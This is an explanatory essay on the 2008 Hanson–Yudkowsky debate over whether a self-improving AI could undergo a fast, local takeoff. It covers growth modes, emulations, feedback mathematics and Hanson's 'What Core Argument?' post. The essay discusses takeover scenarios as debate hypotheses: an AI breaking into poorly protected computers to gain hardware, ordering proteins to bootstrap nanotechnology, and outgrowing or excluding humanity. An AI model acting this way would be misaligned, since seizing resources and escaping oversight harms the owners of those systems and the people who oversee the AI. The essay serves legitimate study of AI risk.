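# Robin Hanson's "What Core Argument?" and the 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky on sudden AI takeoff

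## What the two men were arguing about

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a single artificial intelligence could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, and that people should prepare for it. Hanson put the chance at less than 1%. On 10 December, four weeks into the main exchange, he published "What Core Argument?", in which he told readers who kept urging him to address the core of the dispute that "there's just not much there." *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) includes the post and the rest of the exchange.

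Hanson taught economics at George Mason University. He had earlier spent nine years writing AI software for a living, according to a grant proposal on the website of the funder Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He worked on what he called Friendly AI, the problem of building a machine whose goals would stay good for people after it became far more capable than they are.

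Hanson and Yudkowsky were the main contributors to *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about systematic errors in human thinking and how people might correct them. It was a group blog until the forum LessWrong started in 2009, according to the Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias* page. Thousands of readers followed the dispute, one of them recalled in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

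The debate began in June 2008 with Hanson's posts on the history of economic growth. Yudkowsky answered on 23 June, and Hanson replied the same day. Hanson reopened the debate on 12 November, and some fifty posts followed over the next five weeks, a few of them by two guests, Carl Shulman and James Miller. On 11 December, the day after "What Core Argument?", Yudkowsky published a list of his positions in reply to another of Hanson's posts, "Two Visions of Heritage". On 15 December he answered Hanson's charge that he, Yudkowsky, was trying to take over the world. The two debated in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The collected volume came out in September 2013. It also contains a transcript of the 2011 debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky, according to MIRI's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate is now available as an eBook* (2013).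 LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists further posts from 2014 and 2017.

### Transformative, fast, local

Three claims in the debate are easy to confuse. The first is that AI will transform economic growth, the second is that the change will be fast once it starts, and the third is that it will be local, meaning that it will happen inside one AI or project and leave everyone else far behind. Hanson accepted the first two, at least in his own sense of "fast".

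Yudkowsky gave his definition on 1 December in a post called "Recursive Self-Improvement", his term for an AI improving the algorithms it thinks with, so that each improvement helps it find the next. He expected "a fast, local increase in capability", or "AI go FOOM", taking "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Foom meant an AI "way the hell smarter than anything else around", able to deliver within a short time technology that humans would need decades to develop. His example was molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, which the AI might start on by ordering custom proteins over the internet. A few days earlier he had granted that humanity is already in a foom relative to the rest of the biosphere. He wanted to know whether "a brain in a box in a basement" could do the same relative to human society.

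In the 1 December post, Yudkowsky also said that most people who rejected his scenario rejected the "fast" part, whereas Hanson had objected to the "local" part. Hanson agreed, writing on 7 December that "the real sticking point seems to be locality."

In "Setting the Stage", on 18 November, Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that somebody should be working on how to make it friendly. Their main disagreement was over how likely a single hand-coded AI was to go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the probability below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Hanson's estimate of Yudkowsky's view may be low, since two weeks later Yudkowsky was calling a fast, local jump "likely".

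### Hanson's forecast

Hanson's own prediction was wild by ordinary standards. He laid it out in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a June 2008 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He argued that over the long run the human economy has grown at a few steady rates, with rare and abrupt switches to much higher ones. He called each period of steady growth a growth mode.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings in the mode |
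|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold | 10 by 2008 |

The hunting figure comes from population growth, from about 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million people in 2 million years. Hanson also suggested, with less confidence, an earlier mode in which animal brains grew. Each switch took much less time than one doubling under the old mode.

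Hanson said that if the next switch resembled the last two, growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold and the world economy would double every week to month. His own numbers imply a slower range, since dividing a doubling time of fifteen years by those factors gives about three months to three weeks. On 7 December he put the speed-up at a factor of a hundred to a thousand and told readers to watch for a transition lasting several years sometime in the next century. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, if the change came on as gradually as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth, and it might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

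Later readers have tended to forget the pace of change Hanson expected. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as expecting gradual change, with various people improving various technologies over decades or centuries. It is right about the various people, but the timescale is hard to reconcile with what he published in 2008.

The table contains only two speed-ups, which is little evidence for predicting a third, and the earlier population figures are rough. Hanson knew this, and when Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series stopped, he put the probability that it would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. He defended using the data because they were among the few concrete guides available. He has since kept to the general picture, but with slower numbers. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later restatement in which the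 transition takes roughly a decade and the economy then doubles every few months or faster.

Hanson expected this to be set off by whole brain emulations, or ems, which are working computer copies of particular people's brains. Engineers would scan a brain finely enough to record the place and type of every part of every neuron. They would combine the scan with models of how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the result on a computer. If the scan and the models were accurate enough, the copy would respond to things as the original person did, and nobody would need a theory of intelligence to build it. Hanson guessed from trends in scanning and hardware that ems were two to six decades away, and most of the veteran AI researchers he listened to thought hand-coded AI was many decades away. Ems were an old idea of his, and one of the abstracts on his page *The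 Economics of Science Fiction* is about what would follow if people learned to upload themselves before they learned to make human-level AI.

Ems would speed up growth because a factory could turn out a trained worker far more quickly than parents and schools can. The cost of these workers would fall as fast as the cost of computing, and a faster-growing economy would put more money into better computers. The machines would not need to become any smarter than people for this to happen. This differs greatly from Yudkowsky's picture, in which the growth comes from minds getting better at improving minds.

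Hanson's "Emulations Go Foom", posted on 22 November, also bears on locality. In it he imagined the race to build the first em. Once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. News of a success would attract enormous investment, and he found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. Making ems cheap enough to sell would then take many small improvements. Sellers would also need regulatory approval, and customers would need months or years to get used to the idea. The winners would be extremely rich, and a leading nation might even dominate the world as Britain once did, but he did not expect anyone to take it over.

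Hanson had already given historical grounds for this in June, in *Outside View of Singularity*. An outside view, a term he borrowed from psychology, means judging a case by the statistics of similar cases instead of by imagining how it will unfold. Hanson claimed that whoever starts a new growth mode gains an advantage, but that this advantage has shrunk with each mode. He argued that fewer generations now fit into a doubling time, so a head start has less time to compound. People have also become better at copying an insight without being displaced by those who had it first, and economies depend on one another more. For example, Britain began the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained a lot on everyone outside it.

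Shulman's reply to the em scenario is the strongest objection to it because it starts from Hanson's own technology. In Shulman's version, a government that controls a large share of the world's computers scans a few loyal experts and runs vast numbers of copies at a thousand times human speed or more. It regularly resets the copies to saved states to keep their loyalties from drifting. The copies would have a unity of purpose that competing firms lack, and the state could get far enough ahead to extend its control over the planet. Hanson answered that twins fight and ideologues split into factions, so he doubted that early copies would cooperate well enough to hold a strong cartel together. He also expected for-profit projects to pick people for sanity and earning power, which seldom go with fanatical loyalty. Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes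 would leave such a project in private hands. Neither man had evidence about how copied minds behave, and there still is none.

### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson had opened the November series with "Fund UberTool?", a puzzle that did not involve AI. He observed that people use tools to make better tools, and that sometimes tools of one kind help improve tools of another, which then help improve the first. When this loop is short and the help is strong, the whole set can improve very quickly for a while, but such bursts usually end soon. By his count, no more than three in human history had been big enough, for long enough, to change the growth rate of the world economy.

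He then asked the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist. A company called UberTool has picked out a promising set of tools and wants millions of dollars to push them through such a burst. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It plans to stay hidden until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. The payoff would be so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment, and he asked what it would take to convince the reader that UberTool had that chance.

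Yudkowsky first replied in the comments that the company would need to be working on something as momentous as the emergence of animal or human brains. He thought farming was too low a standard. He added that he would distrust UberTool if it talked about return on investment, because people who believed in such a plan probably wouldn't talk that way.

The next day Hanson offered the real case of Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who invented the mouse, who he thought had come closer than anyone else he knew of to carrying out such a plan. In a 1962 paper Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and he foresaw in some detail what those tools would look like. His team went on to develop hypertext and forerunners of the graphical interface. In a single demonstration in San Francisco in 1968, he showed a thousand computer professionals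 the mouse, video conferencing and email. Hanson asked what odds a sensible observer would have given this team of "taking over the world".

Engelbart's team did not take over anything. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. In "Friendly Teams", on 15 November, Hanson argued that most tools need "thousands of small insights" besides the few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He did not think the team had failed for lack of one missing insight, and he thought that travelling forward in time to see modern software would hardly have helped Engelbart. The team's tools had not made it radically productive even at improving those tools. Hanson asked why, if nobody would believe in UberTool, anyone should believe in a small team of AI minds, or a single AI mind, that does the same thing.

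Engelbart's case is an imperfect test of the UberTool plan. Hanson acknowledged that Engelbart never proposed to outgrow the world, and Engelbart showed his best work to a thousand colleagues instead of keeping it to himself.

Yudkowsky made a different objection on 26 November, in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". He argued that Engelbart's tools did too little to help their makers build better tools. A word processor makes it easier to cut and paste, but the hard part of writing or inventing happens in brain processes that no software of the time could affect, so someone who looks 20% more productive may be only 2% better at the work that leads to the next improvement. A small team also gets nearly all its technology from outside. If it creates 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% gain in its own productivity speeds up that progress by only half a percent, which is easy to miss. He wrote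 that it would be "a different story" if the UberTool were itself a mind and could take over more and more of the thinking that the outside world had been doing for it.

Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed on the facts of the Engelbart case. Both thought that a small group depends on the many people outside it for most of its progress. Hanson expected the same to be true of an AI project, but Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently capable AI to stop depending on outsiders.

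## Yudkowsky's case for a fast, local takeoff

Yudkowsky expected an AI to outgrow its helpers, and his argument starts with what has produced improvements on Earth so far. In his June 2008 post "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", he used the term "optimization process" for anything that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Randomly jumbling the parts of a car would almost never produce a vehicle, so whatever produces cars reliably must be doing a great deal of optimizing. Natural selection optimizes organisms, and human brains optimize tools and ideas.

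As optimizers, natural selection and the human brain have stayed nearly fixed while their products changed. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies, but they did not alter how it works. Yudkowsky found only a handful of exceptions, such as cells, DNA and sex, and noted that biologists build whole histories of life around them. Writing and science help people use their brains better, but a modern physicist has the same cortex and cerebellum as the first farmers. Progress still sped up because some discoveries make others easier, but all of them came from brains of roughly constant power.

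An AI that could rewrite its own code would remove this limit. Suppose someone asks it for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, except that the AI's own memory runs on the old algorithm. It can install the new one and work on the next problem with a better mind. Yudkowsky thought this was very different from humanity improving itself through farming or science. He suspected that people miss the difference because they cannot observe their own brain's algorithms at work, and said that one has to look at a chimpanzee to see those algorithms vary.

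Yudkowsky therefore thought that Hanson was extending the wrong graph, because a plot of output against time is a guide to the future only while the optimizer stays the same. If the next big invention were a series of drugs that each raised IQ by five points, he could believe that the economy would double every seven years or so. But he saw no reason why a self-rewriting AI should follow the one-month doubling time that Hanson had extrapolated from past growth.

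### From simple interest to a feedback loop

In "Recursive Self-Improvement" Yudkowsky explained the difference using the example of a bond. If it pays $10 a year and the owner spends the money, the total received grows linearly, y = mt, where m is the yearly payment. If the owner buys more bonds with each payment, those bonds pay too, so growth depends on how much is already there. The equation becomes dy/dt = my, where m is now the interest rate, and its solution for a starting sum of 1 is exponential growth, y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky's general recipe was to replace y = f(t), a process that follows some curve over time, with dy/dt = f(y).

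A single reinvestment does not create a loop in which income keeps rising. In "Sustained Strong Recursion", on 5 December, Yudkowsky imagined a friend on $100,000 a year who buys one $10,000 bond and spends its $500 coupon every year. The friend now earns $100,500 and will never earn more. Yudkowsky suggested testing for a loop by adding money to the system and watching whether income keeps rising as a result.

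He applied the same check to the chipmaker Intel. He guessed that if its engineers received computers from ten years in the future, chips might double in power every seventeen months instead of every eighteen. He then supposed that the engineers were themselves software running on Intel's chips. The first doubling would take eighteen months, the next nine because the engineers would be thinking twice as fast, and the one after that four and a half. Infinitely many doublings would fit into three years, so on paper computing power would become infinite. Yudkowsky said that this was "not the tiniest bit realistic" and that physical limits would stop it. He used the example to show that running on computers matters much more than using them.

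He also knew of self-improvement loops that had failed. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be run on itself. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, the extra speed might let it find a few more savings, for a total of 24%, then 24.8%, and the gains would level off at 25%. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, was more ambitious. It used rules of thumb to solve problems and could revise those rules, including the rules for revising rules. It won a championship in the war game Traveller without having played a human before, but its self-improvements led to too few new ones, and it stopped improving.

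Yudkowsky compared these cases to a pile of uranium. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others, and k is the average number of further splits that each split causes. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first pile to sustain itself, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes, but with a k of 0.9994 the reaction would have died away. In this analogy, the compiler and EURISKO had a k below 1.

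### Stall or explode

Yudkowsky described history as a chain in which natural selection improved brains at a steady or slightly rising pace, and brains of fixed design then accumulated knowledge exponentially or slightly faster. A self-improving AI would use the knowledge at the end of this chain to improve the intelligence that produces it. The result, he wrote, "should either flatline or blow up." A gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he likened to flying through an extremely narrow keyhole.

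A simple equation, not Yudkowsky's own, can test this step. Suppose an AI's ability y starts at 1 and grows according to dy/dt = y^p. The exponent p sets how strongly ability feeds back into improvement. Doubling the AI's ability doubles its rate of improvement if p is 1, but raises that rate by only 41% if p is 0.5.

| p | Solution | Ability at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 36 |
| 0.9 | (1 + t/10)¹⁰ | 1,024 |
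| 1 | e^t | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | (1 − t/10)⁻¹⁰ | infinite at that moment |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | already infinite at t = 1 |

Exactly exponential growth is indeed a narrow target, since it requires p = 1, but every value between 0 and 1 gives growth that neither stalls nor explodes. With p = 0.5, the AI gains more ability in each unit of time than in the last, while its percentage growth rate falls to a sixth of its initial value by t = 10. An AI would stall as the compiler did only if it hit some other obstacle, such as running out of possible improvements. The feedback loop alone therefore does not imply that an AI must either stall or explode, and Yudkowsky needs a further premise about which returns are likely. He once commented that sublinear returns would make the looped process slower than the original, but his own recipe gives the opposite result for a square root. By t = 10, the looped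 process reaches 36, while the original curve, y = √t, reaches only about 3.

Yudkowsky supported the premise by arguing that if brains of fixed design have produced exponential progress over time, his recipe gives dy/dt = e^y, which explodes faster than any row of the table. He did not claim that an AI would literally follow this equation, but he thought it would be odd for progress to follow the same curve as before once computers were doing the research. The weak point is the assumption that fixed brains alone produced the exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones in which ideas get steadily harder to find, and technology grows exponentially only because the number of researchers does too. If Jones is right, the historical curve already includes a great deal of reinvestment, and adding the loop again is a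 mistake.

Growth can still explode in Jones's model if AIs do the research, because more efficient AI lets more AI researchers run on the same computers. The exponent then becomes 1 + λ − β, where λ is lower when researchers duplicate more of one another's work and β is higher when ideas get harder to find more quickly. Growth explodes if λ is larger than β. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds a similar threshold in a newer model, where growth keeps accelerating only if the model's measure of returns is above 1 and is slower than exponential if it is below 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds that AI researchers may run short of computers for their experiments, in which case the process fizzles out.

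These models replace Yudkowsky's keyhole with a quantity that has to be measured, but measuring it may not be enough to tell whether growth will explode. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that returns observed over a limited stretch can neither prove an explosion nor rule one out. It also shows that if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, growth can never become infinite in finite time, however large the gains. But growth does not have to be infinite to be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace.

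Yudkowsky relied little on the equations. He doubted that solving them could show how such an AI would actually develop. He expected bottlenecks, windfalls and sudden insights, and thought that feedback would magnify even small ones. He kept to the qualitative forecast that AI would "go FOOM". Hanson still criticized the growth mathematics, mainly for leaving out the many other factors that slow such feedback loops down.

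### From chimpanzee to human

Yudkowsky's evidence about returns came mostly from human evolution. He assumed that natural selection, which searches blindly by trying small changes to existing genes, had put roughly constant pressure on brains to improve. If better brains had become much harder to find, each step should have taken far longer than the one before. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*.

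Yudkowsky also argued from the size of the human brain, which is about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size and about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. It did not need to be a hundred times as large or, as far as he could tell, take a thousand times as many genes to build. Yet people can do things that no number of chimpanzees could do together. He concluded that a search for better brain designs meets no diminishing returns "up to at least the human level."

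The gap between the two species also "lightly" suggested to Yudkowsky that general intelligence has a threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone fits the last gear. He was cautious because a few million years leave room for a long series of separate changes, and because early humans may have differed from other apes partly in being more curious, a difference AI developers could learn little from.

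Yudkowsky also saw a loophole in the argument. Intelligent designers might take the easy improvements first and then slow down, even though blind evolution had sped up. He thought this story was contrived to produce a gentle takeoff, and asked why the easy improvements should run out at the human level and not far above it. The question is fair, but it isn't evidence about what happens above that level. The fossil record covers one lineage and one very unusual method of search, and it ends with humans. Hanson said he could not follow how brain sizes showed that returns were not diminishing.

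Yudkowsky later treated this as the central unsolved problem. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he called it the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and set out three answers, which he labelled fizzle (k below 1), combustion (k slightly above 1) and explosion (k far above 1). He attributed combustion roughly to Hanson. He also quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who saw the key issue as whether an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky still defended the explosion, but he called his one-sentence version of the fossil argument "incredibly oversimplified" and asked for formal models that historical evidence could refute.

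### Spare hardware, insight and speed

In "Hard Takeoff", on 2 December, Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect sudden jumps even without self-improvement. One was a hardware overhang, a large supply of computing power that an AI could start using all at once. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors, improving so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It might then break into badly protected computers across the internet, or do paid work and rent more machines. Even if ten thousand times the hardware made it only ten times faster at improving itself, every later improvement would run on all the new machines. Human ancestors took around five million years to evolve brains five times as large, whereas a successful AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

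Yudkowsky also argued from the speed of computers. Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2008 performed two billion steps a second. He suspected that the brain does so much in parallel mainly to make up for being slow. If so, people already owned computers capable of very fast thought but did not know how to program them, and the first project to learn how would make a sudden, huge advance. On 11 December he added that a processor performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. He saw no reason why the number of steps in a takeoff should fall within that fairly narrow range, where the takeoff would seem neither instant nor endless to people.

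He also expected insight to produce a jump in ability. Calculus made many physics problems easier at once, and an AI that came to understand how minds work might gain as much. He thought the fastest part of the takeoff would begin when the AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

This argument rests on guesses about software that nobody had written. Yudkowsky admitted that a stupid program would gain little from more hardware, and said he would not fear Cyc, Lenat's later database of common-sense knowledge, even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

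### Why the gains would stay in one place

None of these arguments shows that a single AI would pull ahead of all the others. Hanson had asked on 23 November why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to the rest. Yudkowsky answered ten days later in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality".

Yudkowsky began by arguing that AIs would have trouble sharing what they had learned. Two AIs with identical code might each see an apple, form their own concept of it and build further ideas on that concept. They would then think in different private languages, and would need a specially designed common language to exchange thoughts. Sharing would be far harder between AIs with different designs. In 2008, programmers could get a database of chess games for a new program, but they could not buy another program's understanding of chess and plug it in. It was usually easier to let the new program learn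 from the raw data.

Yudkowsky argued that improvements to code would meet the same barrier, since an AI can change its own source code much more easily than it can adapt the change to an unrelated AI's code. General insights would be easier to share, but only between AIs that understood what an algorithm was for and how to rebuild it. AIs with that understanding could do AI theory themselves, so a takeoff should already have begun. He allowed that AIs of one family might share what they learned if their makers designed them to, and that superintelligences might overcome the barrier altogether.

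The argument depends heavily on the state of the field in 2008, when every project Yudkowsky knew of had its own architecture. It also covers only direct trade between AIs. Human engineers can copy a published method or hire the people who know it, and a rival can make the same discovery a few months later. These rivals would catch up too late only if the takeoff were fast, so Yudkowsky's case for locality depends partly on his case for speed.

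Yudkowsky argued that even if the AIs shared their algorithms, people would be left out, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a biological brain, and even emulations would be hard to upgrade. He added that people might not get the gains economists expect weaker partners to get from trade, because training and checking a worker takes time and effort. An AI thinking thousands of times faster than a person might not find it worth the time to explain the job.

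### What could and could not happen

Yudkowsky considered three scenarios possible. First, programmers with little understanding might build a mind duller but much faster than their own, which might improve itself to the level of a very smart person, come to understand intelligence and take off. This was his "major nightmare scenario", because nobody would have settled the AI's goals. Second, programmers with deep understanding might build an AI that checked every change to itself to keep its goals intact. Third, an AI unable to improve itself might progress fairly smoothly as its programmers improved it, even up to average human ability. He thought this third scenario less likely and said it would count against him to some degree.

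Yudkowsky did not expect a crude self-improving AI to climb from stupidity to the level of a very smart person and stop there, because he expected the slope to be steepest at that point. He also did not expect many specialized AIs to trade skills while the whole economy sped up together, which he took to be Hanson's view, though he warned that he might have misread Hanson. He argued that a human skill such as biological research draws on so much of the mind that an AI able to match it could learn many other jobs. He compared a world of narrow experts to an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs.

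Of the outcomes Yudkowsky ruled out, the remaining one is tested most directly by today's AI systems. He did not expect programmers to be able to take an AI that does little to modify itself to the human level, then to the level of a very smart person and somewhat beyond, and have it keep improving smoothly. He thought an AI that capable should already have understood its own workings and taken over the job of improving itself.

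## Hanson's post and Yudkowsky's answers

Hanson doubted that any one AI could improve itself so well that it left everyone else behind. In "Wrapping Up", on 7 December, he set out what he thought this would require. He distinguished a system's architecture (its most important and least modular features) from its content (its many small modular features, such as pieces of knowledge and skill). He imagined a large community of AI developers who have real customers, follow common architectural standards and share content. If AIs improve mainly by gathering content, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead. One project could get far ahead only if architecture mattered a great deal and the project kept finding better architectures.

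Hanson imagined twenty deep insights, each of which doubled the system's effectiveness and so helped the project just enough to find the next. Together they would make the system 2²⁰, or about a million, times as effective, which he thought was "nowhere near enough". In AI research he had seen the same few architectural ideas recycled repeatedly, in systems that had too little content. He asked what evidence there was for a dense series of powerful architectural insights, and whether natural selection had ever found one.

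The day before, in "Shared AI Wins", Hanson had answered Yudkowsky's argument that AIs of different designs could not share what they had learned. He said that almost every new technology starts out in many incompatible styles and then settles on standards. He added that AI visionaries had little reason to make their systems compatible, but sellers of commercial software did. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture. When Yudkowsky brought up human babies, Hanson replied that babies are genetically primed to look for certain patterns, and that adults then direct their attention and tell them a great deal. Yudkowsky pictured an AI as much like a baby but with far less built in, while Hanson thought it would need to inherit large parts of what humanity already knew.

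Yudkowsky thought "Wrapping Up" avoided a weak point. In his view, it is much easier to argue that AIs will not outpace one another than that AIs as a group will not outpace people, and AIs indifferent to people could agree to exclude them. Hanson answered that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to endanger these by exterminating humans. So even if Hanson was right about locality, people's safety would depend on those laws and property rights lasting.

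### The objections in "What Core Argument?"

Three days later Hanson began "What Core Argument?" by estimating how much growth Yudkowsky's scenario needed. In that scenario, a seed AI (a first, limited AI designed to improve itself) would go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in roughly a week. Hanson guessed that its capability would have to grow by over twenty orders of magnitude. He said this was far beyond both the usual historical comparisons and what the vast majority of AI researchers, growth economists and other specialists would estimate.

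Yudkowsky disputed the figures in the comments under the post, writing that twenty orders of magnitude in a week "doesn't sound right", except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected an AI to reach a critical point after some years of work, improve by two to six orders of magnitude between that point and nanotechnology, and improve further after that.

Hanson explained that he was measuring an AI's total capacity to do things, something like economic product. He reasoned that since the world has about ten orders of magnitude of people, an AI able to take it over must have roughly ten orders of magnitude more capacity than one person, and that it would presumably start far below a person. This accounts for only half of his figure of twenty orders of magnitude. The other half requires the AI to start out ten billion times less capable than one person, and he gave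 no reason for putting it so low.

Twenty doublings is roughly a million-fold gain, or six orders of magnitude. Hanson had dismissed that gain as nowhere near enough, but it is the top of the range that Yudkowsky thought would lead to nanotechnology. Much of their disagreement was about what such an AI could do next. On 2 December Hanson had doubted that a few proteins ordered by mail would be enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, are already fairly general molecular factories and can copy themselves. Hanson answered that a week-old AI that had done nothing visible except order the proteins would need extreme intelligence to build from them an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's. Yudkowsky's point about ribosomes makes a small start conceivable, but it doesn't show how quickly the industry could grow.

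Hanson also asked why anyone should accept Yudkowsky's grouping of self-improving AI with the origin of life and the origin of human minds. Yudkowsky gave no direct answer under the post, but it is clear from his other posts that he chose those two events because each produced a new kind of optimizer, while farming and industry left the human brain as it was. This is a sensible reason to expect a large change. But the two events are so unlike each other, and so unlike a software project, that they give little idea of how fast an AI would improve or whether it would have close rivals.

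Hanson next criticized the growth mathematics. He wrote that dozens of factors usually develop together and several of them speed one another up, yet the total usually grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model that includes only two factors that help each other, and omits the rest along with diminishing returns, can produce growth that accelerates to infinity. A real foom would need a feedback loop much stronger than everything holding it back.

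Hanson had made the same point on 4 December in "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", named after sales forecasts that stay flat and then shoot upwards. He imagined founders who study many models of demand for their product and find that almost all fall into two classes. Investors lose most of their million dollars in the slow class and soon make billions in the fast class. The founders argue that even a 0.1% chance of the fast class justifies the investment. Hanson objected that very few million-dollar investments have ever made billions, however many models predict it.

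Yudkowsky agreed that the vast majority of AIs would not take off, but pointed out that Microsoft and Google had. He thought that human economies slow down partly because of poor incentives, regulation and taxes, which would not affect a single mind. He asked for an argument that returns must diminish at a deeper level, and Hanson answered that people make the easiest improvements first. Hanson's comparison is a good reason to doubt that any particular AI project will succeed, but a weaker reason to doubt that some project eventually will, and Yudkowsky's scenario needs only one.

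Hanson also noted that Jed Harris, a chip expert, seemed to disagree with Yudkowsky's guess that better computers would barely speed up Intel's engineers. If chip designers do depend heavily on the latest chips, the industry already has a strong feedback loop, yet it has grown only at a steady exponential rate. Yudkowsky had said that such a loop could explain why the growth was exponential. Evidence that designers depend this heavily on new chips would help Hanson's case, but one expert's comment is weak evidence.

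Hanson still could not follow the argument from brain sizes. On 4 December he had called the fourfold difference between human and chimpanzee brains "far from sufficient" to show that natural selection had not hit diminishing returns. He asked whether any existing research backed the claim, and Yudkowsky did not know of any. Replying to "What Core Argument?", Yudkowsky said that he expected diminishing returns in mind design eventually, but not before the human level. He gave two other reasons not to expect them just above that level: nothing makes human intelligence a special point on the scale, and human thinking has many visible flaws.

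Hanson accepted that because blind evolution designed the brain, its architecture could probably be improved substantially. He denied that this shows how much architecture matters compared with content, or how easily anyone could find many improvements quickly. In the post, he had quoted Yudkowsky's question about how much of AI reduces to large insights, followed by a passage on the brain's haphazard design, which he mistook for the answer. Yudkowsky replied that the passage was unrelated to the question, which was simply what he had been thinking about that day, but he did not answer the question.

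Yudkowsky did defend the argument from flaws. He said scientists spend very little of their mental effort on key insights, compared with chasing red herrings, clinging to silly ideas and going to the bathroom. Correcting this, he argued, would speed up the thinking part of science by at least three orders of magnitude. Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

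The analogy works against the claim that flaws are easy to fix because they are easy to see. Yudkowsky's thousandfold figure also counts red herrings as waste, although researchers often have to follow a red herring to find out that it is one. But the analogy is a little unfair to him, because a self-improving AI would start with a working mind, the equivalent of a finished car, and could test changes to that mind one at a time.

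### Tested and untested theories

Several of these objections came from a rule Hanson had set out in "Test Near, Apply Far". New theories are easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar cases before using them on distant ones. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote. He preferred to rely on growth economics, where hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking theories against data and against one another. Nobody had checked Yudkowsky's ideas about recursion this way.

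Yudkowsky replied in "Underconstrained Abstractions", on 4 December, that past data often fit several theories that predict different futures. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power on a chip. Chips might improve simply as time passes. They might improve because investment in factories and research has grown even faster, with diminishing returns. Or their progress might depend on how much thinking researchers do. All three theories fit the record because the researchers have always been people thinking at human speed, but they predict different rates of progress once the researchers are programs running on the chips.

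Yudkowsky asked Hanson to suppose that in 1970 computers had become able to run a human-equivalent researcher in real time. He asked whether chips would have kept improving at the same pace as in our world, and which tested theory gives the answer. Hanson pointed to his 1998 paper, "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence". It used one of the simplest standard models, in which productivity rises with practice. Yudkowsky read the paper and objected that the model made workers cheaper but never faster.

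Hanson answered that economists normally combine the number of workers, their hours, their speed and their training into one quantity of labour. Yudkowsky thought this hid the most important difference, since ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. He argued that anyone whose chips became a hundred times faster could run more researchers or run the same ones faster, whichever worked better, so the benefit must be at least as great as speeding up time a hundredfold. This is a good argument as long as experiments and factories speed up too, which Yudkowsky had assumed in his example of researchers running on chips.

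By 8 December Yudkowsky suspected that Hanson was applying the rule more strictly to conclusions he disliked. Both had modelled a world nobody had seen, and Yudkowsky wanted to know how many new assumptions one could add to a standard model before it counted as untested. Hanson thought specialists in economic growth should judge, and suggested his colleague Garrett Jones. Yudkowsky was willing to hear from Jones, but noted that these specialists had professional experience only with humans.

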